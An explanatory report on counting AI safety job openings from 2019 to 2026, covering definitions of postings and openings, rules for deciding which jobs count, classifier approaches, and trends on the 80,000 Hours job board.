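# Counting AI safety job openings: how many there are, which roles they are for, and how both changed from 2019 to 2026

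## Postings, openings and headcount: what each number measures

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable models. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the technical work into empirical research, which involves experiments on existing models to find and reduce risks, and theoretical research, which is mostly mathematics and argument about how future systems might behave. Many of the people who do empirical research are software engineers. Other people in the field work on governance, policy and advocacy, and its organisations also need staff for recruitment, accounting and office management.

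The best-known employers are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and the Center for AI Safety also employ researchers. Governments came later. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and other countries followed. Universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, founded in 2016. Some smaller companies also hire for this work.

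Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety jobs. Estimates have to come from job adverts, employers' hiring pages or lists of organisations with estimated staff numbers, and these sources measure different things.

### One employer, four numbers

A posting is one advert for a job, on a job board or on the employer's own site. An opening is one position that an employer is trying to fill now, with or without an advert. A hire is one person joining the payroll. Headcount is the number of people on it. Estimates of headcount are often given in full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time staff as one full-time employee.

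A hypothetical nonprofit has 20 full-time staff. In March its director advertises for one research engineer. In April she finds the money for a second position and makes offers to two finalists. Both accept, and she takes the advert down. They start work in May. Also in May, she promotes one of her existing engineers to team lead without considering outside candidates, and a policy analyst leaves. She replaces neither the analyst nor the promoted engineer.

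| End of month | Live postings | Openings | Hires during the month | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| April | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| May | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |

For a few days in April this employer had two openings and one posting. The table shows neither the second opening, which began and ended between two month-ends, nor the promotion. Over the three months the employer had one posting and made two hires, and its headcount grew by one. The posting count matches the headcount growth only by coincidence, because headcount would have grown by two if the analyst had stayed. If one of the new engineers worked half-time, FTE would have grown by 0.5, still with two hires.

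In *Unemployment and Vacancies*, the labour economist Farm (2009) gives the general rule that hires equal the change in employment plus separations (departures), which here is 2 = 1 + 1. His example is a firm so large that ten people leave every month, and it replaces them with the first ten qualified applicants. It makes 120 hires a year and its headcount stays the same. Such a firm can easily report how many people it hired, but it may be unable to say how many vacancies it has on a particular day, because it never stops recruiting.

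### The official definition of a job opening

Governments have had to settle what an opening is, and the American definition is a useful standard. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, known as JOLTS, a position counts as open on the last business day of the month only if it meets three conditions:

- There is a specific position, with work waiting for whoever fills it. Part-time, temporary and seasonal positions count too.
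- Somebody could begin the work within 30 days, even if the employer has little hope of finding the right person that soon.
- The employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment, which means the single workplace that has the position.

Active recruiting includes advertising, interviewing, accepting applications and asking around by word of mouth, so an opening can exist without a posting. If the director in the example had started asking colleagues to suggest a new policy analyst, she would have had one opening and no posting at the end of May. The Bureau excludes positions open only to internal transfers or promotions, positions that start more than 30 days ahead, and positions for which an employer has hired someone who has not yet started work. It also excludes work that will go to outside contractors, consultants or temporary agency staff.

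Quite a few AI safety vacancies would not meet the official definition of an opening. An expression of interest, which collects applicants without a specific position to fill, fails the first condition. A research fellowship that takes applications in March for a June start fails the second, as does a university post that begins with the academic year. A frontier lab that considers only its own product engineers for a place on its safety team does not have an opening in the official sense, and neither does a nonprofit that wants a freelance researcher for six months. Some listings are not jobs at all. The 80,000 Hours job board also lists career-development opportunities, grants and awards, and lets readers hide the career-development items. A government post that requires a security clearance is harder to classify, because the work may be available but no outsider could start it within a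 month.

A post that has been vacant for a year still counts as an opening if the employer is still looking and the work could start soon. Some jobs that never appear on a job board count too. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience, and that such roles may often go unadvertised. Such a role is an opening if the employer is already approaching candidates, but probably not if the employer would merely hire the right person if one turned up.

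JOLTS does not help in counting AI safety jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, it samples about 21,000 American workplaces, and the published figures are broken down by broad industry, region and size of workplace. AI safety is not an industry in that classification, and the Bureau keeps individual employers' answers confidential. The survey's method is still instructive. An August 2026 Bureau article by Larry Akinyooye, Mark Crankshaw and Sean McIllece points out that JOLTS does not use online listings. An employer can advertise one job on several sites and in several cities, and can leave the advert up after the job is filled. Asking employers directly for a number avoids most of these problems.

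Akinyooye and his colleagues also tested whether employers with several workplaces report the same openings more than once. They searched data from June 2021 to May 2022 for workplaces of the same firm where one contact person had reported the same number of openings in the same month. After review, they flagged 69 likely overcounts among 91,809 reports, or 0.08 percent. The search could only catch firms with at least two workplaces in the sample, so they also compared single-site firms with firms that have many sites. Openings rates rose by similar amounts in both groups, which is evidence against widespread double counting. Nobody has done a comparable check on raw counts of job board adverts.

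The Bureau's openings rate divides openings by the sum of employment and openings, which is all jobs, filled and unfilled. At the end of March the invented nonprofit had a rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. The openings and employment figures must cover the same employers, so dividing the AI postings on one website by a separate estimate of the field's headcount does not give an openings rate.

### Stock and flow

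Postings can be counted as a stock, meaning the number live on one day, or as a flow, meaning the number employers newly post over a period such as a month. Openings and headcount are stocks, and hires are a flow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a year's monthly flows can be added up to get an annual total, but monthly stocks can't. For example, adding up the postings live on a board at the end of each month would count a job that stays up for three months three times. The Bureau therefore publishes an annual average for openings instead of a total.

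A simple formula connects the two:

stock = flow × average time open

The average number of live postings equals the number of new postings per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open, a relationship known as Little's law. If employers put up 10 new postings a month and each stays open for 45 days, or 1.5 months, about 15 are live on a typical day. The table below varies the two inputs and treats every month as 30 days.

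| New postings a month | Average days open | Live on a typical day | New postings in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 120 |
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 20 | 45 | 30 | 240 |
| 20 | 22.5 | 15 | 240 |

In the second row, employers offer the same number of jobs as in the first but take longer to fill them, so the board shows twice as many postings. A visitor who sees 30 live postings cannot tell whether employers are filling jobs more slowly or the number of new jobs has doubled. In the last row, employers advertise twice as many jobs and fill them twice as fast, so the number of live postings stays the same.

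The change from the first row to the second also takes time. Suppose employers post one job every three days and, from 1 January, each new posting stays up for 90 days instead of 45. For the first 45 days the total stays at 15, because new postings replace the old ones as they expire. For the next 45 days postings arrive and none expire, so the total climbs to 30. Someone who compared the board in mid-February with the board at the end of March would report that it had doubled in six weeks. The formula describes averages in a steady state, so it is wrong during the climb: on day 60 there are 20 live postings, but 10 a month for three months would predict 30. Farm thinks it is close enough for quarterly vacancy statistics, because vacancies turn over quickly compared with how many there are at any one time. Repeated readings of employers' pages can measure how quickly AI safety postings turn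 over.

Economists used the formula first to estimate vacancies from hires, on the assumption that every hire begins with a vacancy. Farm objects that many do not. Some employers recall a former worker or take on somebody who wrote to them unprompted, and in an American survey of 1980, 28 percent of employers said they had not recruited for the position they filled most recently. He therefore adds a factor *b*, the share of hires that a vacancy precedes:

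vacancies = *b* × hires per month × average duration in months

If an employer hires 10 people a month, spends 1.5 months on each search and fills 30% of its jobs without searching, it has 10 or 11 vacancies on a typical day (10 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 10.5). Farm takes the unusual view that hiring determines the number of vacancies, not the reverse, because a firm decides how many people it wants before it decides how to find them. If he is right, an employer that posts more adverts for the same planned jobs may get more applicants but will not necessarily hire more people.

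American data show that openings and hires can be only loosely related. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, studied individual JOLTS reports from 2001 to 2006. Workplaces that reported no openings at the end of a month made 42 percent of all hires in the following month. Part of the explanation is that some positions open and close between two month-ends, as in the invented example. Hires in the next month also varied widely by industry, from 0.7 per opening in health and education to 3.1 in construction.

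Fast-growing employers tend to fill vacancies faster, so a count of live openings can understate their hiring relative to that of slower-growing employers. Davis and colleagues estimated that workplaces with stable employment filled 1 to 2 percent of their vacancies per day, while workplaces that grew by 7 percent or more in a month filled more than 10 percent per day. A vacancy lasts about 50 days on average at 2 percent a day and about 10 days at 10 percent, so two employers with the same number of live openings may differ fivefold in how many people they hire. These figures come from the whole American economy two decades ago, and specialist research posts may well fill more slowly. Still, there is little reason to expect the ratio of hires to openings to be the same across AI safety employers, or to stay the same as they grow.

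### Three kinds of source

Job-board archives record postings. Counting the postings live today gives a stock, and an archive that dates each posting also gives the flow, meaning how many jobs were posted in each period, so these archives are the natural source for measuring change over several years. Their contents depend on how each board collects its jobs. The 80,000 Hours board lists jobs chosen by its staff, which it describes as "handpicked". AI Safety Careers, a board still in its trial phase, draws on employers' career pages, their recruitment software and direct submissions. Because boards take listings from the same employers, adding two boards' totals together counts many jobs twice.

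Employers' own hiring pages also give postings, before anyone has made a selection. Many employers run these pages on recruitment software such as Greenhouse, Lever or Ashby, which publishes the open roles as a machine-readable list, or hiring feed. Reading the feed once gives the employer's stock of postings on that day. To measure the flow, someone has to save the feed repeatedly and note which postings are new. A feed lists every role the employer advertises, including those in sales and accounting, so whoever does the counting must decide which roles are safety roles.

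Field maps list the organisations in a field. Some record little else. *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, including blogs, newsletters and podcasts, so the number of entries doesn't indicate the number of jobs. Other maps estimate the staff at each organisation and add up the estimates to get a headcount. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 FTE, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. This figure measures filled jobs, so it would stay the same if all those organisations stopped recruiting, at least until people began to leave.

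None of the three numbers directly measures hires, which a job-seeker might care about most. A posting that disappears may have ended in one hire, two hires, or a cancelled search. Farm cites Swedish employment-service surveys from the early 1990s suggesting that at least 90 percent of vacancies ended in a hire. Those were ordinary vacancies in one country, and the share could easily be lower at AI safety nonprofits, which may lose a grant or decide that no applicant is good enough.

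## Which jobs count as AI safety jobs

Counting AI safety postings or staff requires deciding which jobs belong to the field. People decide by employer, by task, by a curator's judgement, or with software that sorts the text of job adverts. The choice of method matters most at frontier labs, because they employ both safety researchers and salespeople.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

Under the employer rule, everyone who works at an AI safety organisation has an AI safety job, including the accountant. Anyone with a list of organisations can apply the rule without reading job adverts. Headcounts from field maps mostly rely on it, although this means they measure organisations more than work. The rule misses safety staff at companies and universities that mainly do something else, and its results depend heavily on whether the list includes frontier labs. The research group Epoch AI found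 that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles within a year, so counting the whole company includes many sales jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a website that collects postings from employers' own hiring systems, keeps Anthropic separate for this reason.

Under the task rule, a job counts if the work itself reduces risk from AI, whoever the employer is. This is probably what most people mean by an AI safety job, but the rule is hard to apply. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a guide that 80,000 Hours revised in August 2024, argues that the great majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the development of more powerful AI, including jobs in sales, marketing and human resources, because they help the company succeed. The guide makes exceptions for safety, governance and security work, but even safety research can have mixed effects. For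 example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole field.

One way to decide which jobs count is to have a curator read each advert, as 80,000 Hours does. Curators can weigh details that no rule anticipates, but an outsider cannot repeat their decisions exactly, and the boundary moves when they change their minds. In July 2026, for example, the board dropped mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, a change that 80,000 Hours explains in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026).

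Software can search millions of job adverts for a phrase such as "AI safety", or sort them with a classifier, a model trained on examples of which adverts to accept. It can find employers that no curator has heard of, and anyone with the same data can repeat the count. But it uses only the text of the advert, and an employer that describes itself as safety-minded may do so in every advert, including those for jobs that don't involve safety work.

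### Six hard cases

The table applies each rule to six jobs. The curator column follows the practice of the 80,000 Hours board, and "probably" marks a guess about what its staff would do. The last column uses a simple search for "AI safety". A classifier can give different answers, depending on its training.

| Job | Employer | Task | Curator | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at a frontier lab | Only if labs count as safety organisations | Yes | Yes | If the company describes itself that way |
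| Lobbyist at a frontier lab | Only if labs count as safety organisations | Depends on the lobbying | Probably, but not at OpenAI in 2024 | If the company describes itself that way |
| Finance manager at an evaluation nonprofit | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
| "Responsible AI" compliance analyst at a bank | No | Only if everyday consumer harms count | Probably not | Probably not |
| Paid red-teaming annotator | Usually not | Yes, if the tests look for dangerous behaviour | Probably not | Often |
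| Three-month safety research fellowship | Only if fellows count as staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No job in the table gets a plain yes or a plain no from all four rules.

Security engineer is the easiest lab job to classify. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* says that protecting powerful models from theft is probably useful however responsible the company is. Lobbyist is harder. The guide credits AI companies with helping to bring about the American executive order on safe AI, but a lobbyist could also spend the year fighting regulation, and the job advert probably won't show which. In 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. A note beside each count said it covered only AI safety, policy and security roles, but the counts could still include lobbying jobs, since these could qualify as policy.

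The board puts no such limit on nonprofits, so it probably includes the finance manager's job. An organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities can't run without someone to manage its money. But the work would be much the same at a museum, so a strict rule based on tasks would exclude the job.

Whether a bank analyst who checks a lending model for discrimination has an AI safety job depends on how broadly one defines AI safety. The analyst prevents harm from AI, though not from the most capable systems. AI Safety Careers' *AI Governance Jobs* page lists a real opening that is roughly similar, for a risk and governance analyst at the credit-reporting company Experian. The page's summary of the job covers data governance, privacy and regulatory compliance, and does not mention AI.

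Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An annotator who does this by the hour may be testing the model's safety or producing data to improve a commercial product. A fellowship may not be an opening in the official sense, but 80,000 Hours lists 26 American policy fellowships as open roles, some of which may be outside AI.

### The dispute over frontier-lab jobs

Critics have argued for years that 80,000 Hours should not advertise any jobs at frontier labs. In 2023 one critic wrote to its staff about jobs in the AI safety category of its job board, such as IT support engineer and full-stack software engineer at OpenAI, and product manager and "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. He complained that such jobs help companies build and sell more powerful AI, and that readers who trusted the board would not know it. The staff removed one engineering job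 at OpenAI because it looked more focused on capabilities than the advert they had originally reviewed, but kept most of the others.

The dispute grew in 2024. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's. Several senior safety staff left, reportedly in part because the team had not received that computing power, and the company dissolved the team. OpenAI had also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Critics concluded that "alignment" in the title of an OpenAI job advert was weak evidence of what the job involved. One critic estimated a 60 percent chance that a particular alignment research job was mostly capabilities work. The advertised duties included writing training code and running machine learning experiments, which could be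 part of either a safety or a capabilities job.

Critics also objected to listing the jobs, arguing that readers take a place on a "handpicked" board as a recommendation of the employer, despite any disclaimers. One critic doubted that the listings did any good, even if the jobs did, because a person who could do valuable safety work at OpenAI would hardly need a job board to hear of the company.

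The board's manager agreed with much of the criticism of OpenAI and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. He had already dropped OpenAI roles with a looser connection to safety, leaving only information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He kept the security jobs because he thought even a reckless company's models should not leak to competitors. He did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. He said the board's purpose was to help people find work on important problems or build skills for it later.

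For research jobs, he relied largely on what OpenAI published about each team. He was comfortable with the alignment team and the team that tracked catastrophic risks, but less sure about the Safety Systems team, where safety work could blend into product work. He refused to list some OpenAI jobs that sounded safety-related. He would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals became less about safety.

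The two sides disagreed mainly about how much to trust those team descriptions. The manager did not expect them to be straightforward lies. His critics answered that OpenAI had broken public commitments before, and that "alignment" is vague enough to cover ordinary product improvement without anybody lying. The critics have a point. The manager's publication test is a better safeguard than the descriptions, although it only works after people have taken the jobs.

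People also disagreed about what counts as a safety job. One critic would count a job only if any qualified person in it would advance safety faster than capabilities, and thought OpenAI almost certainly had no such job. Others replied that somebody who researches and publishes ways to prevent catastrophic failures has a safety job, even if the employer never uses the results. Anyone counting postings has to use a definition closer to the second, because an advert doesn't show the net effect of a person's work. The count still depends on employers describing jobs honestly. Leaving out the three labs would remove 95 postings from the 2026 list.

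### Training software to find the jobs

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has trained a classifier for a related problem, counting jobs that involve building AI rather than just using it. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, used Lightcast's collection of 484.6 million American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. They worked on a subset of 56,000 postings, some chosen at random from the whole collection and some from postings that mention AI or machine learning, because a purely random subset would have contained few relevant examples.

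1. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand and found 230 AI development jobs. They asked whether the job directly contributes to building AI systems and whether it requires technical AI skills. A yes to the question about contribution was enough. If the answer was "maybe", the job counted only if it clearly required the skills.
2. The researchers wrote more than 60 rough labelling rules. Some looked for words: "build machine learning pipelines" suggested an AI development job, and the title "attorney" suggested the opposite. Other rules put a question to a language model, for example to separate a business analyst who helps develop an AI product from one who builds dashboards. A statistical model compared where the rules agreed and disagreed, and combined them into a provisional label for each posting.
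3. They used 50,000 of these provisionally labelled postings to train a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that here gives a yes or no for each posting.
4. They tested it on 108 other postings that they had labelled by hand, 45 of which were AI development jobs. The classifier found 95.6 percent of those jobs, and 86 percent of the postings it accepted were correct. That works out as 43 jobs found, 2 missed and 7 false alarms.

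The classifier found about 1.6 million AI development postings over the whole period. CSET's previous method, which counted every posting in certain occupations, gives 80 million on the same data. Job titles explain part of the difference. By the new definition, 52 percent of postings for data scientists were AI development jobs, compared with 94 percent for machine learning engineers.

An AI safety version could ask whether a job directly reduces risk from AI and whether it requires specialist safety knowledge. With CSET's rule for combining the answers, the six hard cases might come out like this:

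| Job | Directly reduces risk? | Needs safety knowledge? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at a frontier lab | Yes | Maybe | In |
| Lobbyist at a frontier lab | Maybe | Maybe | Out |
| Finance manager at an evaluation nonprofit | No | No | Out |
| "Responsible AI" compliance analyst at a bank | Maybe | Maybe | Out |
| Paid red-teaming annotator | Yes | No | In |
| Three-month safety research fellowship | Yes | Yes | In |

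Small changes in the answers change whether some jobs count. The lobbyist's job counts if the advert lists expertise in AI safety as a requirement, and the annotator's job stops counting if a labeller is unsure whether the testing reduces risk. Two experts can usually agree on whether a job involves building AI, but the OpenAI dispute suggests that they would agree much less often on whether it reduces risk. At least two people should therefore label each posting independently and publish how often they disagree.

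A bigger difficulty is that AI safety jobs are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 40 million postings in a year are AI safety jobs, and a classifier finds 95 percent of them while wrongly accepting 1 in 1,000 of the other postings. It returns 950 real AI safety jobs and about 40,000 false ones. For half of its results to be correct, it could wrongly accept only about 1 in 42,000 of the other postings. A test on 108 postings cannot measure an error rate that low. CSET's test set also had a much higher share of relevant jobs than the real market, where they make up less than 1 percent of postings. An AI safety version would need to be tested on a realistic mix of postings, and someone would need to check a large sample of the postings it accepted by hand.

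The training examples would need to include many postings that resemble AI safety jobs but aren't, such as those for engineers who work on the safety of self-driving cars and salespeople at companies that talk about safe AI. Deleting each employer's standard description of itself from the postings would help. CSET's data also covers only the United States, so a worldwide count would need other sources. It would be more practical to start with a smaller collection in which safety jobs are less rare, such as the daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings available from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page.

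### How a wide net raises the count

In late May 2026, AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* page had 237 active roles. The whole board had about 504, including another 110 under governance and 157 under compliance and risk. AI Safety Careers keeps its scope deliberately broad. It includes technical roles at frontier labs and warns readers that not every role is purely about AI safety, so neither 504 nor 237 is a count of AI safety jobs alone.

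AI Safety Careers' safety category included research and engineering jobs at organisations such as METR and LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI design. It also included an engineering job on self-driving cars at Bosch, an engineering job building training infrastructure at xAI, a marketing internship and two calls for expressions of interest. AI Safety Careers also counted a six-day programme on AI chips and an "incubator week" for new organisations as roles in this category.

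Some of the jobs listed under compliance were hourly. The board had a red-teaming job with a company called Alignerr at $15 to $75 an hour, and AI Safety Careers' *AI Compliance Jobs* page had an xAI "tutor" job at $45 to $100 an hour, annotating legal data to improve the company's models. Testing models for weaknesses can reasonably count as safety work, but annotating legal data can't. The governance category included a volunteer position, a fund for journalists and a job called "AI CEP" at an employer called "XYZ". The "AI CEP" description is identical to that of a supposed job at a Warsaw university in the compliance category, so both are probably test entries.

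Frontier labs account for many of the irrelevant jobs in the total. On one page of 20 listings, AI Safety Careers' *Curated AI safety and governance jobs* had 11 adverts for Anthropic "Applied AI Architects", who help customers and partners use the company's models. The board spread them across its safety, governance and compliance categories. Together with an account executive and a communications lead, they bring the number of listings that would fail the task rule to 13 of the 20. Another page listed 20 OpenAI jobs that were far more relevant, including an alignment researcher and several roles writing rules on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Reducing the total by a single percentage would not correct it, because the share of irrelevant jobs varies so much between employers.

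Commercial job boards can define AI safety jobs even more loosely. In March 2026, Inference Jobs claimed 1,614 jobs on its *AI Safety Jobs* page, including a startup community manager at the cloud company Nebius and a compiler engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia.

Recruiters' growth figures are also suspect. The blog AI Talent Report said that Anthropic had 890 open roles in the second quarter of 2026, up 112 percent in a year, and that "AI Safety & Alignment" was the top hiring category. The growth figure is unverified, and Epoch AI found that the top category was sales and related work. Even if total openings did rise by 112 percent, safety hiring may not have grown as fast. Given Epoch AI's figures for the share of sales jobs, such a rise would mean that sales openings nearly quadrupled while all other openings grew by about 76 percent.

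## The 80,000 Hours job board: AI postings from 2018 to 2026

80,000 Hours' job board has the longest run of published figures of any board that lists AI safety jobs. The figures begin in 2018, when the board showed about 20 vacancies at a time, and include a count of its AI postings for the three years to March 2026. In 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals, which provides introductory courses, said on its page *Working on AI Safety* that it no longer kept its own job board and recommended 80,000 Hours' board instead.

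All these figures count jobs the board's staff chose to list. If the number of AI postings rises, employers may be advertising more jobs, or staff may be searching harder or accepting more of what they find.

### How a job gets onto the board

According to the job board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours staff keep a list of organisations and regularly check their vacancy pages. They also hear of jobs from experts, colleagues and people who submit them through a form. Someone then reviews each role, which normally takes less than a minute if the organisation and type of role are familiar. If not, the reviewer takes a longer look and sometimes asks an outside expert. Roles that pass go onto the board, and a public spreadsheet lists them all.

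A role can qualify for the job board by helping someone contribute to solving one of the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or by giving them "career capital", meaning the skills, connections and credentials to work on those problems later. 80,000 Hours expects career capital to be a main benefit of many junior roles. A count of AI safety jobs based on the board may therefore include jobs that do little to reduce risk from AI now.

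The staff know they miss jobs. They think the board may under-represent new organisations they haven't heard of, jobs outside the United States and Britain, and large organisations with too many roles to review. Missing jobs at new and large organisations could be a serious problem for counting AI safety jobs, because the field has many young nonprofits and a few very large employers.

The list of organisations also affects the trend. When staff add an employer that has been hiring for years, they may start to list all its suitable adverts at once, which raises the count even though nobody has created a job. 80,000 Hours warns that the number of roles in a problem area fluctuates and does not show how important it thinks the area is.

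### All causes, 2018 to 2024

The board lists jobs in AI and several other causes, including biosecurity, global health and animal welfare, and most of its published totals combine them all.

In an undated forum update, 80,000 Hours announced that a major redesign had taken the board from about 20 vacancies to over 100. The update dates from between August and October 2018, because it includes an article from that August and mentions an upcoming fellowship deadline of 1 November. It covers the previous four months, so the redesign could have happened as early as about April.

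By December 2018, staff were updating the board every two weeks and adding more than 50 vacancies a month, according to 80,000 Hours' notes to its annual review. The vacancies already included AI jobs. In the review, 80,000 Hours (2019) reported that readers had used the board to find jobs at DeepMind and the Center for the Governance of AI.

The earliest yearly total, for 2019, comes from a forum post by 80,000 Hours about what it could and could not offer. The later totals come from its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

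| Year | Postings published | Average per month | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1,000 | 83 | |
| 2020 | 1,820 | 152 | +82% |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 268 | +76% |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 360 | +34% |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 434 | +21% |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 458 | +6% |

The rise from 2019 to 2020 is less certain than the later ones because the 2019 figure is a round number and 80,000 Hours has since changed how it tracks some of its metrics.

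The number of postings depends on how many listings staff review and how selective they are, as well as on how many suitable jobs exist. Its more than fivefold growth in five years therefore doesn't show that suitable jobs grew as much. In 2019 staff reviewed 20,000 job listings and published 1,000 of them, or 1 in 20. If they had accepted 1 in 11, they would have reached the 2020 total with no increase in the number of jobs. Early in 2020, 80,000 Hours planned to publish between 1,000 and 3,000 postings that year. It could only plan such a number if its own capacity limited the total more than the supply of jobs did.

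That capacity grew during 2018, when the board's manager went up to half time, and by early 2020 one person had the board as their main focus. In about 2022, 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to run the board and announced in *Open position: Head of Job Board* that it wanted to "considerably increase" its investment. The fastest growth in postings therefore came in years when staff were putting more work into the board. Growth slowed to 6 percent in 2024, but it is hard to tell whether staff had by then found most of the jobs they were looking for or had reached the limit of what they could process.

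Reader clicks on vacancies rose more than sixfold from 2020 to 2024, from 146,532 to 961,519, while the number of postings tripled. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that clicks had tripled in two years. Clicks measure the size and interest of the audience, so they don't help estimate how many jobs employers were offering.

The best source for the number of live postings is *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board*, by High Impact Engineers, a group that helps engineers find socially useful work. It uses saved copies of the board's regular update emails, each of which gave the total number of jobs and the number of new ones. Between May 2022 and February 2024, the total stayed between 680 and 880.

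Dividing the number of live postings by the number added each month gives a rough estimate of how long postings stayed up. In 2023 staff published 434 a month, so 680 live postings would mean an average of 1.6 months on the board, and 880 would mean 2.0 months. The figures for late 2018, with over 100 live and over 50 new each month, also suggest about two months. The typical posting may well have been up for less time than this, because a few adverts that stay up all year raise the average.

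High Impact Engineers also concluded that the rate of new postings was steady, because most emails announced between 80 and 110. The yearly totals, which are a better guide to the rate, show a 21 percent rise from 2022 to 2023. A range of 80 to 110 is wide enough to hide a rise of that size. The emails also changed from fortnightly to weekly at some point, and 100 new postings in a weekly email is twice the rate of 100 in a fortnightly one. The official total for 2023 averages exactly 100 a week, which fits weekly emails, since fortnightly emails of the same size would add up to only about half the total.

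### AI postings alone

There is no known count of AI postings alone for 2019 to 2022. 80,000 Hours' table of yearly totals doesn't break them down by cause area. The published summary of its November 2020 review covers career changes, staffing and fundraising but gives no count of AI jobs, and its review of 2021 and 2022 reports growth in clicks on the board.

A rough guess for the missing years is 260 AI postings in 2020 and 630 in 2022, if AI had the same share of the board as in 2023, about 15 percent. There is no reason to assume the share was constant before 2023, since it rose by eight percentage points in the following year. It may have been higher than 15 percent in 2019, when the board was smaller and staff spent about 80 percent of their time on a short list of priority problems that included AI. 80,000 Hours could probably find the actual numbers in its records.

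Real figures are available from 2023. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 80,000 Hours reports that it posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67 percent. The number rose throughout 2023 and then levelled off. It reached a new record in January 2025, but the article doesn't give that month's figure.

Multiplying by 12 gives about 756 AI postings in 2023 and 1,260 in 2024. AI's share of the yearly totals rose from about 15 to 23 percent, while postings for all other causes fell slightly, from about 4,450 to 4,240. If staff had just become better at finding jobs of every kind, postings for other causes should have grown too. So either AI employers were advertising more jobs or staff were giving AI more of their attention, and quite possibly both.

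A later dataset extends the record. It contains every posting that the board filed under AI safety and security between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, which comes to 3,654 postings from 540 organisations. 80,000 Hours gave the data to an outside researcher, who published counts for the whole three years. The counts sort some of the postings by type of employer:

| Type of employer | Postings | Share of all 3,654 |
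|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies, including Google and Meta | 645 | 18% |
| 53 nongovernmental organisations | 440 | 12% |
| Governments and other public institutions | 386 | 11% |
| Universities and colleges | 229 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 1,954 | 53% |

Anthropic stands out with 253 postings, as does Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) with 215. Together they account for about one posting in eight.

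The table seems to contradict 80,000 Hours, which says that nonprofits were the most common type of employer in its AI postings in 2023 and 2024, except briefly in early 2024, when companies and governments each overtook them. The researcher identified universities by words in their names and nongovernmental organisations by judgement, and left more than half of all postings unsorted (the last row). This probably explains the discrepancy, because many of the unsorted postings could be at lesser-known nonprofits. The dataset also runs a year past 80,000 Hours' article, and the mix may have changed since.

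### Splitting the three-year total

The published counts do not divide the 3,654 postings by year, but one detail makes it possible to split them in two. In mid-2024 the board's staff introduced a new label, "strategy", for some roles. After 1 June 2024 they attached it to 298 AI safety and security postings, which were 12.2 percent of all such postings after that date. The rest is arithmetic:

1. If 298 postings are 12.2 percent of the total after 1 June 2024, that total is 298 ÷ 0.122, or about 2,440.
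2. The remaining 1,210 or so must have come earlier.
3. The later period lasted 21.3 months, so it averaged about 115 postings a month. The earlier one lasted 14.6 months and averaged about 83.
4. 80,000 Hours' average for 2024 was 105 a month. If June to December 2024 ran at that rate, those seven months account for 735 of the 2,440.
5. That leaves about 1,705 postings for the 14.3 months from January 2025 to 9 March 2026, or about 119 a month.

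The first three steps are fairly reliable. The percentage is rounded, so the true share could be from 12.15 to 12.25 percent, but this changes the later total by only about 10 postings in either direction. The rise from 83 to 115 postings a month, or 39 percent, does not depend on any other source.

Steps 4 and 5 are riskier because they combine two sources. They assume that the roles 80,000 Hours calls "AI-related" are the same postings that the dataset lists under AI safety and security. A job on biological weapons risk from AI, for example, might be in only one of these groups. They also assume that both sources count repeated postings the same way, and that the second half of 2024 matched the average for the year.

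The two sources can be compared for the period before June 2024. At 80,000 Hours' average rates, the board would have posted about 610 AI roles from 13 March to the end of 2023 and 525 from January to May 2024, or about 1,130 in total. The dataset has about 1,210, which is 7 percent more. Some or all of that gap is expected, because the number of AI postings rose throughout 2023 and the dataset leaves out the first ten weeks of that year, when it was presumably lowest. The totals would match exactly if the board had posted about 28 AI roles a month in those weeks, which is possible but low compared with the year's average of 63. The two categories therefore seem to overlap closely, although similar totals don't prove that they contain the same postings.

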